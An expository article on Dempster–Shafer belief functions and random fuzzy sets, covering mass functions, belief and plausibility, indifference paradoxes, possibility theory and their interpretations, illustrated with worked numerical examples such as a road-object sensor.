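# Random fuzzy sets and belief functions: representing uncertainty when knowledge is partial

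## Mass functions, belief and plausibility

The theory of belief functions is a mathematical framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It is also called evidence theory or Dempster–Shafer theory, after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Like probability theory, it distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible answers to a question, but it can also assign weight to a group of answers as a whole without dividing it among the members. Engineers and statisticians have applied the theory to robot perception, medicine, target tracking, auditing and risk analysis. Random fuzzy sets extend it by letting an answer belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1. Denœux's lecture course at the Université de technologie de Compiègne, *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (2026), presents random fuzzy sets as a common framework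 for sets, probabilities, belief functions and possibility theory, a theory of graded possibility built on fuzzy sets.

A simple example shows why such a framework is useful. Suppose all we know about a quantity X is that it lies between a and b. A set represents this exactly, and we can calculate with sets. If x lies in [−1, 1] and y in [1, 2], then exp(x + y²) must lie in [1, e⁵]. But a set can't represent degrees of doubt. If an urn holds 99% black balls and 1% white ones, the set of possible colours for the next ball is {black, white}, just as it would be if the proportions were reversed. We need probabilities to represent that difference, which may suggest expressing all information, including the interval, as a probability distribution.

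### Ignorance and the uniform distribution

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variability in the process that produces an outcome, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when people are unsure of the fixed value of a physical constant. The two often occur together. In a classification problem, a new case where two classes overlap has high aleatory uncertainty, and a case far from all the training data has high epistemic uncertainty. Probability is a natural way to describe chance. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that the physical properties of dice and coins fix the probabilities, since a perfect cube rolled vigorously is equally likely to land on any face. When we know only that X lies in [a, b], no such device fixes the probabilities.

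When all we know is that X lies in an interval [a, b], the standard way to get a distribution is Laplace's principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. This gives the uniform distribution on [a, b], which contains more information than the interval did, as a change of variable shows. Take a and b positive and let Y = 1/X. Knowing that X lies in [a, b] is the same as knowing that Y lies in [1/b, 1/a], so indifference should make Y uniform too. But if X is uniform, Y has density 1/((b − a)y²), which is largest at the low end of its range, so X and Y cannot both be uniform.

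Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, works through the wine/water paradox, usually credited to Richard von Mises. All we know about a mixture of wine and water is that the ratio of wine to water, X, is between 1/3 and 3. We want the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water. A uniform distribution on X gives (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. The ratio of water to wine, Y, is also between 1/3 and 3, and X ≤ 2 holds exactly when Y ≥ 1/2. A uniform distribution on Y therefore gives the same proposition a probability of (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16, even though our information is the same.

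The same problem arises with finite lists of answers. If an object is either a pedestrian or a vehicle, the principle of indifference gives each a probability of 1/2. Splitting "vehicle" into "car" and "truck" gives three possibilities with probability 1/3 each, so the probability of a pedestrian drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although nobody has learned anything about the object.

Defenders of the principle reply that the list of possibilities is itself part of our knowledge, and that we should apply indifference to the finest list compatible with what we know. Denœux answers that any list can be refined further, and that in some problems the choice of variables looks completely arbitrary. In the wine/water case, requiring a variable that treats wine and water alike narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. A uniform distribution on the logarithm of the ratio and a uniform distribution on the fraction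 of wine in the mixture both stay the same when wine and water swap roles, but the first gives log 6/log 9, or about 0.815, and the second gives 5/6, or about 0.833. The difference is small enough that few people would care in practice, but a rule for translating information into probabilities should give one number.

Philosophers know the problem best from Bertrand's paradox, which concerns chords drawn at random in a circle. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that there are exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to separate the chord problem into several distinct problems, which Louis Marinoff tried to do, unsuccessfully in Shackel's view. The other is to show that the chord problem is well posed, which was E. T. Jaynes's approach.

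Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, instead attributes the paradoxes to the assumption that complete ignorance must be a probability distribution. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in any contingent outcome as in each of the parts that make it up. Additivity rules this out. Suppose an outcome A consists of two exclusive parts, and all three have probability p. Then p = 2p, so p = 0. By the same argument, the complement of A has probability 0, so the total is 0 instead of 1. Norton concludes that ignorance is incompatible with additivity, and separately with Bayesian conditioning. I find this the most useful diagnosis of the paradoxes because it identifies the property that a better representation has to give up.

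### Weights on sets of answers

Belief functions need not be additive. They are defined for a question with exactly one correct answer, X, and a set Θ of all the possible answers, which Shafer named the frame of discernment. For now, we assume that Θ is finite. The frame reflects what we know at a given time, so it can be incomplete. A list of diseases may omit one that medicine has not yet discovered, and many industrial disasters have followed scenarios that no risk analyst had listed. The frame also has to be detailed enough for the evidence. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, remarks that if the clues at a burglary suggest an inside job, Sherlock Holmes needs a frame that distinguishes insiders from outsiders.

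A mass function m gives each subset A of Θ a number m(A) between 0 and 1, with m(∅) = 0 and the masses of all subsets summing to 1. The number m(A) is the degree to which the evidence supports "X is in A" and nothing more specific. Subsets with positive mass are called focal sets. A mass function differs from a probability distribution on Θ in that m(A) is never divided among the elements of A. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, calls each mass an atom for this reason.

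Two numbers then describe the standing of any proposition A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all focal sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all focal sets B that share at least one element with A

Belief, Bel(A), is the weight of evidence that implies A. Plausibility, Pl(A), is the weight of evidence compatible with A. Every focal set either shares an element with A or lies entirely outside it, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A), and Bel(A) never exceeds Pl(A). The contour function, pl(θ) = Pl({θ}), gives the plausibility of each single answer.

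Three kinds of mass function come up constantly:

- A vacuous mass function has m(Θ) = 1. Every proposition short of Θ itself has belief 0, and every non-empty one has plausibility 1. This is total ignorance.
- A Bayesian mass function has only single answers as focal sets. Belief and plausibility then coincide and form an ordinary probability measure.
- A consonant mass function has nested focal sets, A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Aᵣ.

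A plain set is also a special case, since "X is in A, for certain" means m(A) = 1. If we know only that X is in [a, b], we put a mass of 1 on that interval. (The real line is not a finite frame, but a single focal set causes no difficulty.) Under Y = 1/X, the mass moves to [1/b, 1/a]. In the wine/water problem, "X ≤ 2" has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and so does "Y ≥ 1/2". Splitting "vehicle" into "car" and "truck" leaves "pedestrian" at belief 0 and plausibility 1. The paradoxes disappear, but the interval from 0 to 1 gives no guidance about whether to bet on X ≤ 2. Deciding that requires a further rule, which is not part of the mass function.

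The vacuous mass function also fits Norton's description of ignorance, because it assigns belief 0 and plausibility 1 to any contingent outcome and to each of its parts.

### The road sensor

Denœux illustrates all this with an intelligent vehicle that has a sensor and a machine-learning algorithm for recognising objects on the road. The frame has three elements: pedestrian, vehicle and anything else. The system has classified an object as "a pedestrian or a vehicle", and there is a 10% probability that the sensor is malfunctioning. If the sensor works, the object is a pedestrian or a vehicle. If it doesn't, the classification is worth nothing and the object could be any of the three. That gives

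m({pedestrian, vehicle}) = 0.9 and m(Θ) = 0.1.

A natural alternative splits the 0.9 into 0.45 on pedestrian and 0.45 on vehicle, and leaves the 0.1 on Θ. The table gives belief and plausibility for all eight subsets under both assignments.

| Subset | m | Bel | Pl | Bel if split | Pl if split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {pedestrian} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
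| {vehicle} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| {other} | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| {pedestrian, vehicle} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {pedestrian, other} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| {vehicle, other} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Θ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two assignments agree on "other" and on "pedestrian or vehicle". They disagree on every subset that separates pedestrians from vehicles, a distinction on which the sensor has provided no information. Putting 0.9 on the pair gives no evidence for or against "pedestrian", whereas splitting it gives evidence of strength 0.45 each way. The split would suit a sensor that had picked up conflicting signs, such as a human outline and a metallic reflection. Applying indifference to the remaining 0.1 as well, by spreading it evenly over the three classes, would give a pedestrian a probability of about 0.483 and hide the malfunction risk.

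Dempster describes each proposition A by a triple (p, q, r), where p = Bel(A) is the probability for A, q = Bel(not-A) is the probability against it, and r = Pl(A) − Bel(A) is the probability of "don't know". For "pedestrian", the triple is (0, 0, 1) on the sensor evidence and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) after the split. For "other", it is (0, 0.9, 0.1) in both cases. In an ordinary probability distribution, r = 0 for every proposition.

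The table also shows that belief is not additive. "Pedestrian" and "vehicle" each have belief 0, while their union has 0.9. In general

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B),

and the inequality is strict whenever some focal set lies inside A ∪ B without lying inside either A or B. Similar inequalities hold for three sets, four sets and so on, following the inclusion–exclusion formula of probability with "≥" in place of "=". Together with Bel(∅) = 0 and Bel(Θ) = 1, the whole family of inequalities characterises belief functions: any function on subsets that satisfies them comes from some mass function.

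It comes from only one, in fact, and there is a formula for recovering it:

m(A) = the sum of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B) over all subsets B of A,

where |A| is the number of elements in A. For a pair this means taking the belief in the pair and subtracting the beliefs in its two members. On the sensor evidence, m({pedestrian, vehicle}) = 0.9 − 0 − 0 = 0.9. After the split it is 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The formula removes whatever support the pair inherits from its members and leaves what belongs to the pair alone. For Θ, one subtracts the beliefs in the three pairs and adds back those in the three single answers, which yields 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.1 on the sensor evidence and 1 − 1.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 after the split. So m, Bel and Pl carry the same information in different forms, and one can specify whichever is easiest to judge. That freedom has a cost in numbers. A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ − 2 free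 masses, against n − 1 free probabilities; with ten answers, that is 1,022 against 9. In practice most people use mass functions with a handful of focal sets, like this one.

The contour function is much shorter, with one number per answer, but it usually loses information. After the split, it is 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.55 for vehicle and 0.1 for other. Masses of 0.35 on {pedestrian}, 0.35 on {vehicle}, 0.2 on {pedestrian, vehicle} and 0.1 on {other} give the same contour function, but they give "other" a belief of 0.1, where the split gave it 0.

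Consonant mass functions, whose focal sets are nested, are the exception because their contour function pl determines them completely. The plausibility of any set A is the largest value of pl among its elements. If the answers are ranked from most to least plausible and Aᵢ contains the top i of them, then m(Aᵢ) = pl(θᵢ) − pl(θᵢ₊₁), and the mass on Θ is the smallest value of pl. For example, if four answers c, d, b and a have plausibilities 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the masses are 0.3 on {c}, 0.2 on {c, d}, 0.2 on {b, c, d} and 0.3 on the whole frame. The sensor's mass function is also consonant, because {pedestrian, vehicle} lies inside Θ. Its contour function is (1, 1, 0.1), and the same subtraction gives back 0.9 on {pedestrian, vehicle} and 0.1 on Θ. The contour function of a consonant mass function has the form of a fuzzy set's membership function, which connects belief functions to fuzzy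 sets.

### Evidence whose meaning depends on chance

So far the masses have come from a judgement about the sensor. A more basic construction explains what the masses are probabilities of. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started from an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each of its points to a set of points in another. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, describes the two spaces as the possible answers to two related questions. We have probabilities for the answers to one question and want degrees of belief about the other.

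Let Ω be the set of possible interpretations of the evidence, with a probability measure P on it. For each interpretation ω, let Γ(ω) be the non-empty set of answers in Θ that remain possible if ω is the right one. Then Γ is a random set, and it induces the mass function

m(A) = P({ω : Γ(ω) = A}).

The belief Bel(A) is the probability that Γ(ω) is contained in A, and the plausibility Pl(A) is the probability that Γ(ω) intersects A.

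For the road sensor, Ω has two elements: ω₁, the sensor works, with probability 0.9, and ω₂, the sensor is faulty, with probability 0.1. If the sensor works, we know that the object is a pedestrian or a vehicle, so Γ(ω₁) = {pedestrian, vehicle}. If it is faulty, we know nothing, so Γ(ω₂) = Θ. The formula gives m({pedestrian, vehicle}) = 0.9 and m(Θ) = 0.1, the same masses as before. If we split the fault into a dirty lens (0.06) and a software crash (0.04), Γ would map both to Θ, and m(Θ) would still be 0.1. Conversely, we can build a random set from any mass function by taking one interpretation for each focal set, with the mass as its probability. Mass functions and random sets therefore represent the same belief functions on finite frames. On infinite frames, random sets are more general, because a belief function can exist there without a mass function.

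Denœux warns that the name "random set" can mislead, because nobody draws a set at random and the true answer is a single element that need not be the outcome of any chance process. In his example, a murder has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20% of the time, could see only that the murderer was a man. This evidence gives a mass of 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the set of all three suspects. The belief-function analysis compares the evidence to a situation in which chance determines what the testimony means, whereas a Bayesian analysis would compare it to one in which chance selects the murderer.

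This construction assumes that the 0.9 probability that the sensor is working stays the same after the classification comes in. That is reasonable if we have no idea what a faulty sensor would output. Denœux makes the same assumption in the general case, where a machine transmits true messages in its normal mode and is completely unpredictable in its faulty mode. If we knew instead that a faulty sensor always outputs "other", the output "pedestrian or vehicle" would prove that the sensor was working, and the 0.9 should rise to 1. The simple model is for cases where we can put a number on a source's reliability but have no model of its errors.

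### What Dempster began and Shafer changed

Dempster's work built on R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument, which aimed to give probabilities for an unknown parameter without a prior distribution, by continuing to believe the probabilities in the statistical model after the data were observed. The argument needed continuous data, but Fisher suggested in 1957 that for discrete data, such as counts of successes, the conclusions might take the form of intervals. Dempster developed this idea into a system of "lower" and "upper" probabilities, now called belief and plausibility, along with a rule for combining independent sources.

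Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and became more interested in the calculus than in its statistical use. He recalls finding the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and chances but not for degrees of belief. Nineteenth-century writers had spoken of distributing one's belief over hypotheses. Shafer took the phrase literally and assigned some portions of belief to groups of hypotheses, without dividing those portions further within the group.

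Shafer (1976) writes in the preface to *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* that he reinterpreted Dempster's lower probabilities as degrees of belief, made the rule of combination fundamental, and dropped the idea that the numbers are lower bounds over a class of Bayesian probabilities. Starting from degrees of belief, one can write down masses for a witness or a sensor directly, without a statistical model or a sample. Shafer credits much of the book's success to its opening chapters, including the way they represented ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question.

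Dempster came to accept the new vocabulary, though he thought the term "belief function" was unnecessarily formal and caused many misperceptions. He and Shafer have similar views on what the numbers mean. Dempster writes that his original terms, lower and upper probability, encouraged people to look for an unknown true probability between the two, but that the theory contains no true probabilities.

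## From random sets to random fuzzy sets

In the road-sensor example, the classification had a precise meaning and only the sensor's reliability was in doubt. Other evidence is vague even when we trust its source completely. Suppose a careful colleague reports that a quantity X is "close to 1.5". Translating this as "X lies in [1, 2]" would make 1.99 entirely possible and 2.01 impossible, though nothing in the report justifies a break at 2. Spreading mass over several intervals would soften the edge, but masses are probabilities of different interpretations, and this report has only one interpretation, which is vague.

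### Evidence that is reliable but vague

A fuzzy set F̃ gives each answer θ in the frame a degree F̃(θ) between 0 and 1, the degree to which θ belongs to the set. The function that assigns these degrees is the membership function. For "close to 1.5" we might choose a triangle that peaks at 1.5 and reaches 0 at 1 and 2:

F̃(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1.5| for x between 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere.

The value 1.5 then has degree 1, 1.75 has degree 0.5, and 2 has degree 0. A fuzzy set removes the sharp edge, but someone still has to choose the degrees, and another person might reasonably draw a wider triangle or a bell curve.

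In the late 1970s Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who had introduced fuzzy sets, gave membership degrees a further use, which became possibility theory. Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, illustrates it with the statement "John is young". If this is all we know, the degree to which 30 counts as a young age becomes the degree to which it is possible that John is 30. The possibility and necessity of an event B are

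Π(B) = the highest membership degree in B

N(B) = 1 − Π(not-B)

On a continuous frame, "highest" means the least upper bound. The definitions require at least one answer to have degree 1, that is, the fuzzy set must be "normal".

In the example, "X ≤ 1.75" has possibility 1, because it includes 1.5. Its negation has possibility 0.5, so the event has necessity 0.5. The event "X is between 1.3 and 1.8" also has possibility 1, but its necessity is only 0.4, because values just below 1.3 have degrees arbitrarily close to 0.6.

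The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of Π(A) and Π(B). Since the answer with degree 1 lies either in B or outside it, at least one of B and not-B has possibility 1. N(B) and N(not-B) therefore cannot both be positive, so a single fuzzy set can support a proposition or its negation, but not both.

### Cutting a fuzzy set into ordinary sets

For any level α between 0 and 1, the α-cut of F̃ is the ordinary set of answers whose membership is at least α. For "close to 1.5", the α-cut is the interval from 1.5 − 0.5(1 − α) to 1.5 + 0.5(1 − α), which is [1.1, 1.9] at α = 0.2 and [1.25, 1.75] at α = 0.5. Raising α shrinks the cut, so the cuts are nested.

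If α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the α-cut becomes a random set. It meets an event B when B contains an answer with membership at least α, which happens with probability Π(B). It lies inside B with probability N(B). For "X ≤ 1.75", the cut lies inside when α is at least 0.5, which again gives a necessity of 0.5. Every necessity measure is therefore a belief function, and the matching possibility measure is its plausibility function. The belief function is consonant because the cuts are nested. On a finite frame, this construction reduces to the subtraction formula for recovering consonant masses from the contour function.

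The converse fails because the necessity of "A and B" always equals the smaller of N(A) and N(B), and belief functions need not obey this rule. When we split the sensor's mass of 0.9 equally, "pedestrian" and "vehicle" each had belief 0.45. No object is both, so "pedestrian and vehicle" had belief 0, whereas under a necessity measure it would have 0.45. On a finite frame the rule holds exactly when the focal sets are nested, so only the consonant belief functions are necessity measures.

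The same consonant belief function can come from two kinds of evidence. Denœux would represent a reliable witness's statement that "John is tall" as a fuzzy set. If several experts or sensors point to nested sets with different degrees of confidence, he would use a consonant mass function. Even when the two representations give the same beliefs, they combine differently with further evidence.

### A fuzzy set for each interpretation

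Evidence can be both vague and doubtful. Denœux (2025), in *Generalised Evidence Theory*, describes a witness who says that Monday's temperature was "high" and who has a 50% chance of being reliable. If the witness is reliable, the fuzzy set "high" constrains the temperature. If not, the temperature could be any value in the frame, which runs from −60 to 60 °C. This gives two fuzzy sets, "high" and the whole frame, each with probability 0.5.

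The general definition keeps the interpretations Ω and the probability measure P of a random set. A random fuzzy set X̃ assigns to each interpretation ω a normal fuzzy set X̃(ω) on Θ instead of an ordinary set. If ω is the right interpretation, we know that "X is X̃(ω)" and nothing more. (On infinite spaces there is also a technical condition: for every α, the map from ω to the α-cut of X̃(ω) must be a random set.)

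Each interpretation gives an event B a possibility Π(B | ω) and a necessity N(B | ω). We don't know which interpretation is right, so we average over them:

Pl(B) = ∫ Π(B | ω) dP(ω)

Bel(B) = ∫ N(B | ω) dP(ω)

Plausibility is expected possibility, and belief is expected necessity. With finitely many interpretations the integrals are weighted sums.

Suppose a friend says her house is "about ten minutes" from the station, and we want to know whether the distance is under 1 km (near), 1 to 5 km (middling) or over 5 km (far). We think she means ten minutes on foot with probability 0.6 and by car with probability 0.4. The three answers have membership degrees 1, 0.4 and 0 if she means on foot, and 0, 1 and 0.7 if she means by car.

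| Event | Possibility, on foot | Possibility, by car | Pl | Bel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| middling | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| far | 0 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0 |
| near or middling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| near or far | 1 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| middling or far | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The plausibility of "near" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Its necessity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on foot and 0 by car, so its belief is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This belief function is not a necessity measure, because "near" and "middling" exclude each other but both have positive belief. It is not a probability distribution either, because belief and plausibility differ.

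We can reach the same numbers by averaging over α. At each level α, the α-cuts of the fuzzy sets X̃(ω) form an ordinary random set, with its own belief function Bel_α and plausibility function Pl_α. Then

Bel(B) = ∫₀¹ Bel_α(B) dα and Pl(B) = ∫₀¹ Pl_α(B) dα.

For α up to 0.4, the cuts are {near, middling} on foot and {middling, far} by car, so "near or middling" has belief 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.7, the walking cut shrinks to {near}, and the belief stays at 0.6. Above 0.7, the driving cut shrinks to {middling}, and the belief rises to 1. The average over α is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, as in the table.

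The two formulas agree because both describe the same random set, the α-cut of X̃(ω), where ω is drawn from P and α is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. Averaging over α for a fixed ω gives possibility and necessity, and averaging over ω for a fixed α gives Pl_α and Bel_α. Bel is a belief function because it comes from this random set.

Fuzziness therefore adds no new belief functions. In the example, masses of 0.36 on {near}, 0.24 on {near, middling}, 0.12 on {middling} and 0.28 on {middling, far} produce the same table. Many random fuzzy sets can share one belief function, but they record the evidence differently, and we need that record when another piece of evidence arrives.

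### Probability, random sets and possibility as special cases

The older representations correspond to restrictions on Ω or on the fuzzy sets:

| Representation | Interpretations | X̃(ω) | Belief and plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain set | one | an ordinary set | 0 or 1 for every event |
| Possibility distribution | one | a fuzzy set | necessity and possibility |
| Random variable | several | a single answer | equal: an ordinary probability |
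| Random set | several | an ordinary set | as in the road-sensor example |
| Random fuzzy set | several | a fuzzy set | expected necessity and possibility |

Under total ignorance, X̃(ω) is the whole frame for every ω. If we were sure that the friend meant walking, her remark would give us a possibility distribution. If we were unsure but replaced both fuzzy sets with sharp ranges of distance, we would have a random set.

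### A normal centre with a vague margin

*Reasoning with fuzzy and uncertain evidence using epistemic random fuzzy sets* (Denœux, 2022) gives a continuous example. Let M be a normal random variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each value of M, let X̃ be the triangular fuzzy set that peaks at M and falls to 0 at M − a and M + a, where the half-width a is fixed. It is as if the colleague had said "X is close to M" and we knew M only up to a normal error. The α-cut of X̃ is the interval from M − a(1 − α) to M + a(1 − α).

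How plausible is it that X ≤ x? At level α, the statement is compatible with the evidence when the left end of the interval is at most x. This has probability Φ((x + a(1 − α) − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging over α gives the upper distribution function. For the lower one, the right end of the interval must be at most x. With φ for the standard normal density and the shorthand G(t) = tΦ(t) + φ(t), which is an antiderivative of Φ, Denœux's two formulas become

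Pl(X ≤ x) = (σ/a) [G((x + a − μ)/σ) − G((x − μ)/σ)]

Bel(X ≤ x) = (σ/a) [G((x − μ)/σ) − G((x − a − μ)/σ)]

The lower function is the upper one shifted right by a. At x = μ, a precise normal variable would give a probability of 0.5. With a = 0.5σ, belief and plausibility are about 0.40 and 0.60, and with a = 1.5σ they are about 0.25 and 0.75. As a shrinks to 0, both curves converge to the normal distribution function. If σ = 0 instead, M is a known constant, and the triangle around it is an ordinary possibility distribution.

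For a random interval, Dempster defined the lower and upper expectations as the means of the left and right ends. At level α, these are μ − a(1 − α) and μ + a(1 − α). The average of 1 − α over all levels is 1/2, so the lower and upper expectations of X̃ are

μ − a/2 and μ + a/2.

The gap between them is a for any σ. The model therefore separates the two sources of uncertainty, using σ for how unsure we are of the centre and a for how loosely the evidence ties X to that centre. A single normal distribution with a larger variance would merge them and have only one expectation, μ. Replacing the triangle with a bell curve gives a Gaussian random fuzzy number, which is easier to combine with others of its kind.

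### Fuzzy sets as data and fuzzy sets as knowledge

Researchers have used random fuzzy sets for two different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the mathematical object is the same. Couso (2025), in *Random Sets and Random Fuzzy Sets*, explains the difference with ordinary sets. The set {Spanish, Portuguese, Italian} might list the languages someone speaks, as a complete and precise description. It might also list the candidates for someone's nationality, in which case only one is right and the set expresses our ignorance. In one of her examples, five of ten people have a set that contains French along with other entries. If the sets list languages, exactly half of the group speaks French. If they list possible nationalities, the proportion of French people could be anything from 0 to one half.

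Fuzzy sets have the same two uses. A fuzzy set can describe precisely how well a person speaks each of four languages, or how dark each pixel of an image is. It can also describe what we know about a position from a GPS reading. GPS specifications give the radii of circles that contain the true position 50%, 95% and 98% of the time. The circles are nested, like α-cuts, and together define a fuzzy set of possible positions, although the receiver is at one exact point. Couso calls descriptive fuzzy sets "ontic" and those that express incomplete knowledge "epistemic".

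The choice affects statistics such as the variance. Suppose a box holds a cheque for an unknown amount between €20 and €60, and you take it. Or suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes you get, each holding an amount in that range. Either way, the random set is constant at [20, 60], so its variance is 0 if we treat the set as the outcome itself. The variance of your gift is also 0 with one box, because the amount is fixed, but with two boxes it could be anything up to 400, the value we get if one box holds €20 and the other €60.

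Statistical tests can also go wrong when they treat intervals as data. Couso considers two scales that weigh the same apples, one to the nearest gram and the other to the nearest tenth of a gram. The coarser scale always produces wider intervals, so such a test will find a consistently large distance between the two samples and reject the hypothesis that their means are equal. An epistemic test would instead compute the range of p-values compatible with the intervals, and would be inconclusive if that range included the significance threshold.

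The random fuzzy sets in the temperature and "ten minutes" examples are epistemic, because Monday had one exact temperature and the house is at one exact distance. Epistemic accounts differ, however, in what they mean by Ω. Inés Couso and Luciano Sánchez consider two random experiments. We know the probabilities for the first, and each of its outcomes ω comes with a fuzzy set that limits the outcome of the second. Belief and plausibility are then bounds on the true probabilities of the second experiment. In Denœux's account, as with the short-sighted witness, Ω contains possible meanings of the evidence, and no second experiment is needed. Both accounts use the same integrals, so the choice between them depends on whether the problem contains a second experiment.

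### How the idea developed

Zadeh proposed the essential structure shortly after he introduced possibility theory. He called it "evidence of the second kind". It consists of a random variable and, for each of its values, a possibility distribution on the unknown. He used it to define expected possibility and "expected certainty", which are the plausibility and belief above. Denœux writes that Zadeh only sketched the theory and that later researchers mostly overlooked it.

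Statisticians arrived at the same mathematical object in a different way. In the late 1970s, Huibert Kwakernaak introduced "fuzzy random variables" as ordinary random variables that we observe only vaguely. In the 1980s, Madan Puri and Dan Ralescu studied random mechanisms whose outcomes are fuzzy sets. The data and knowledge interpretations have therefore coexisted almost from the beginning, often under the same name.

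During the 1980s, Mitsuru Ishizuka, Ronald Yager and Hideyuki Ogawa extended Dempster–Shafer theory directly by replacing the yes-or-no condition that a focal set lies inside B with a degree of inclusion, which each measured differently. Yen (1990), in *Generalizing the Dempster-Shafer Theory to Fuzzy Sets*, objected that such measures can be insensitive to substantial changes in the evidence. He instead cut each fuzzy focal set into its α-cuts and divided its mass among them in proportion to the differences between successive α levels.

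In Yen's example, the frame is the integers from 1 to 10. A fuzzy focal set A has membership 1 at 4 and 5, falling in steps of 0.25 on either side. Its cuts {4, 5}, {3, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {1, …, 8} each receive a quarter of A's mass. The event B is also fuzzy, with degree 0 at 1, 0.5 at 2, 1 from 3 to 5, 0.9 at 6, 0.6 at 7 and 0.3 at 8. Each cut supports B to the lowest degree that B has within it, which is 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 respectively. These average 0.6, so A contributes 60% of its mass to the belief in B. When Yen changed the shape of A in three ways, this figure moved to about 63%, 50% and 68%. Yager's measure gives 50% for the original A and for all three changed shapes, because it depends on a single critical element.

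Yen's criticism of Yager is fair, but it matters only when the question itself is fuzzy, such as whether X is "fairly large". For an ordinary event B, their calculations agree. Denœux presents both as possible definitions of belief in a fuzzy event.

Couso and Sánchez later proved the α-cut formula for general probability spaces. Denœux then developed the epistemic version, for finite frames in 2020 and for general ones in 2022. Earlier authors had treated fuzzy focal sets as an add-on to Dempster–Shafer theory. Denœux treated the random fuzzy set as the basic object, with Dempster–Shafer theory and possibility theory as two special cases that share one rule of combination. Random sets can already produce all of these belief functions, but his 2025 lecture gives two reasons for using random fuzzy sets. The theoretical reason is that some evidence, such as the likelihood functions of independent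 samples, should be combined by the rule of possibility theory instead of Dempster's. The practical reason is that belief functions on continuous variables had lacked a convenient family of models that Dempster's rule preserves, comparable to the normal family in ordinary probability.

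## Two readings of belief and plausibility, and how each is updated

Users of belief functions compute Bel and Pl from the masses in the same way but disagree about what the results measure. In the road-sensor example, "pedestrian or vehicle" had belief 0.9. We can read 0.9 as the lowest possible value of the proposition's true probability, or we can read it as the strength of the evidence for the proposition, without assuming that the proposition has a probability at all. The two readings give the same numbers until we learn something new. Each reading then has its own updating rule, and the two rules can give very different answers.

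### Bounds on an unknown probability

On the bounds reading, the answer follows an ordinary probability distribution that we know only in part. Each way of dividing the 0.9 between pedestrian and vehicle, and the 0.1 among all three classes, gives a distribution that fits the sensor's masses. The set of all distributions P with Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A) for every A is the credal set of the belief function. For the sensor, it consists of all distributions that give "other" a probability of at most 0.1.

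*A new approach to updating beliefs*, a 1990 report by Fagin and Halpern (2013), states the basic theorem, which Dempster already knew. Bel(A) is the lowest probability of A in the credal set, and Pl(A) is the highest. To reach the lowest, we put each focal set's mass outside A whenever the set has an element there. Only the focal sets contained in A then contribute, and their masses add up to Bel(A).

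Some sets of probability distributions have bounds that no belief function can match. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives an example with three events, exactly one of which will occur. We know only that each has a probability of at most 1/2, so each pair has a probability of at least 1/2. A belief function with these bounds would assign belief 0 to each event and 1/2 to each pair. It would therefore need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

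### Support without a probability

Dempster and Shafer both reject the reading of belief and plausibility as probability bounds. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, a reply to Pearl and others for a 1992 journal issue, Shafer recalls that he chose the name "belief function" to distinguish the numbers from such bounds.

In his account, we get a degree of belief by comparing our evidence to a standard example with known chances. His main example is a randomly coded message. Betty knows the right answer to our question and gives Sally a set of answers that contains it. Sally draws a code at random, independently of the set, and uses it to send us the set as a coded message. We know the possible codes and their chances, but not which code she drew, so we decode the message with each of them. If codes with a total chance of 0.9 turn it into "pedestrian or vehicle", and the others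 turn it into the whole frame, we get the sensor's masses. The 0.9 is the chance that Sally drew one of the first group of codes, and the object on the road was not drawn at random.

A second story shows why he denies that Bel is a bound. Betty tells him that a tree fell on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9. But those earlier witnesses testified about other things, and no series of similar cases gives a frequency for trees falling on his car. He refuses to call Bel(A) a lower bound for P(A) because "There is no P(A)." The credal set can still be defined mathematically, but he gives it no meaning.

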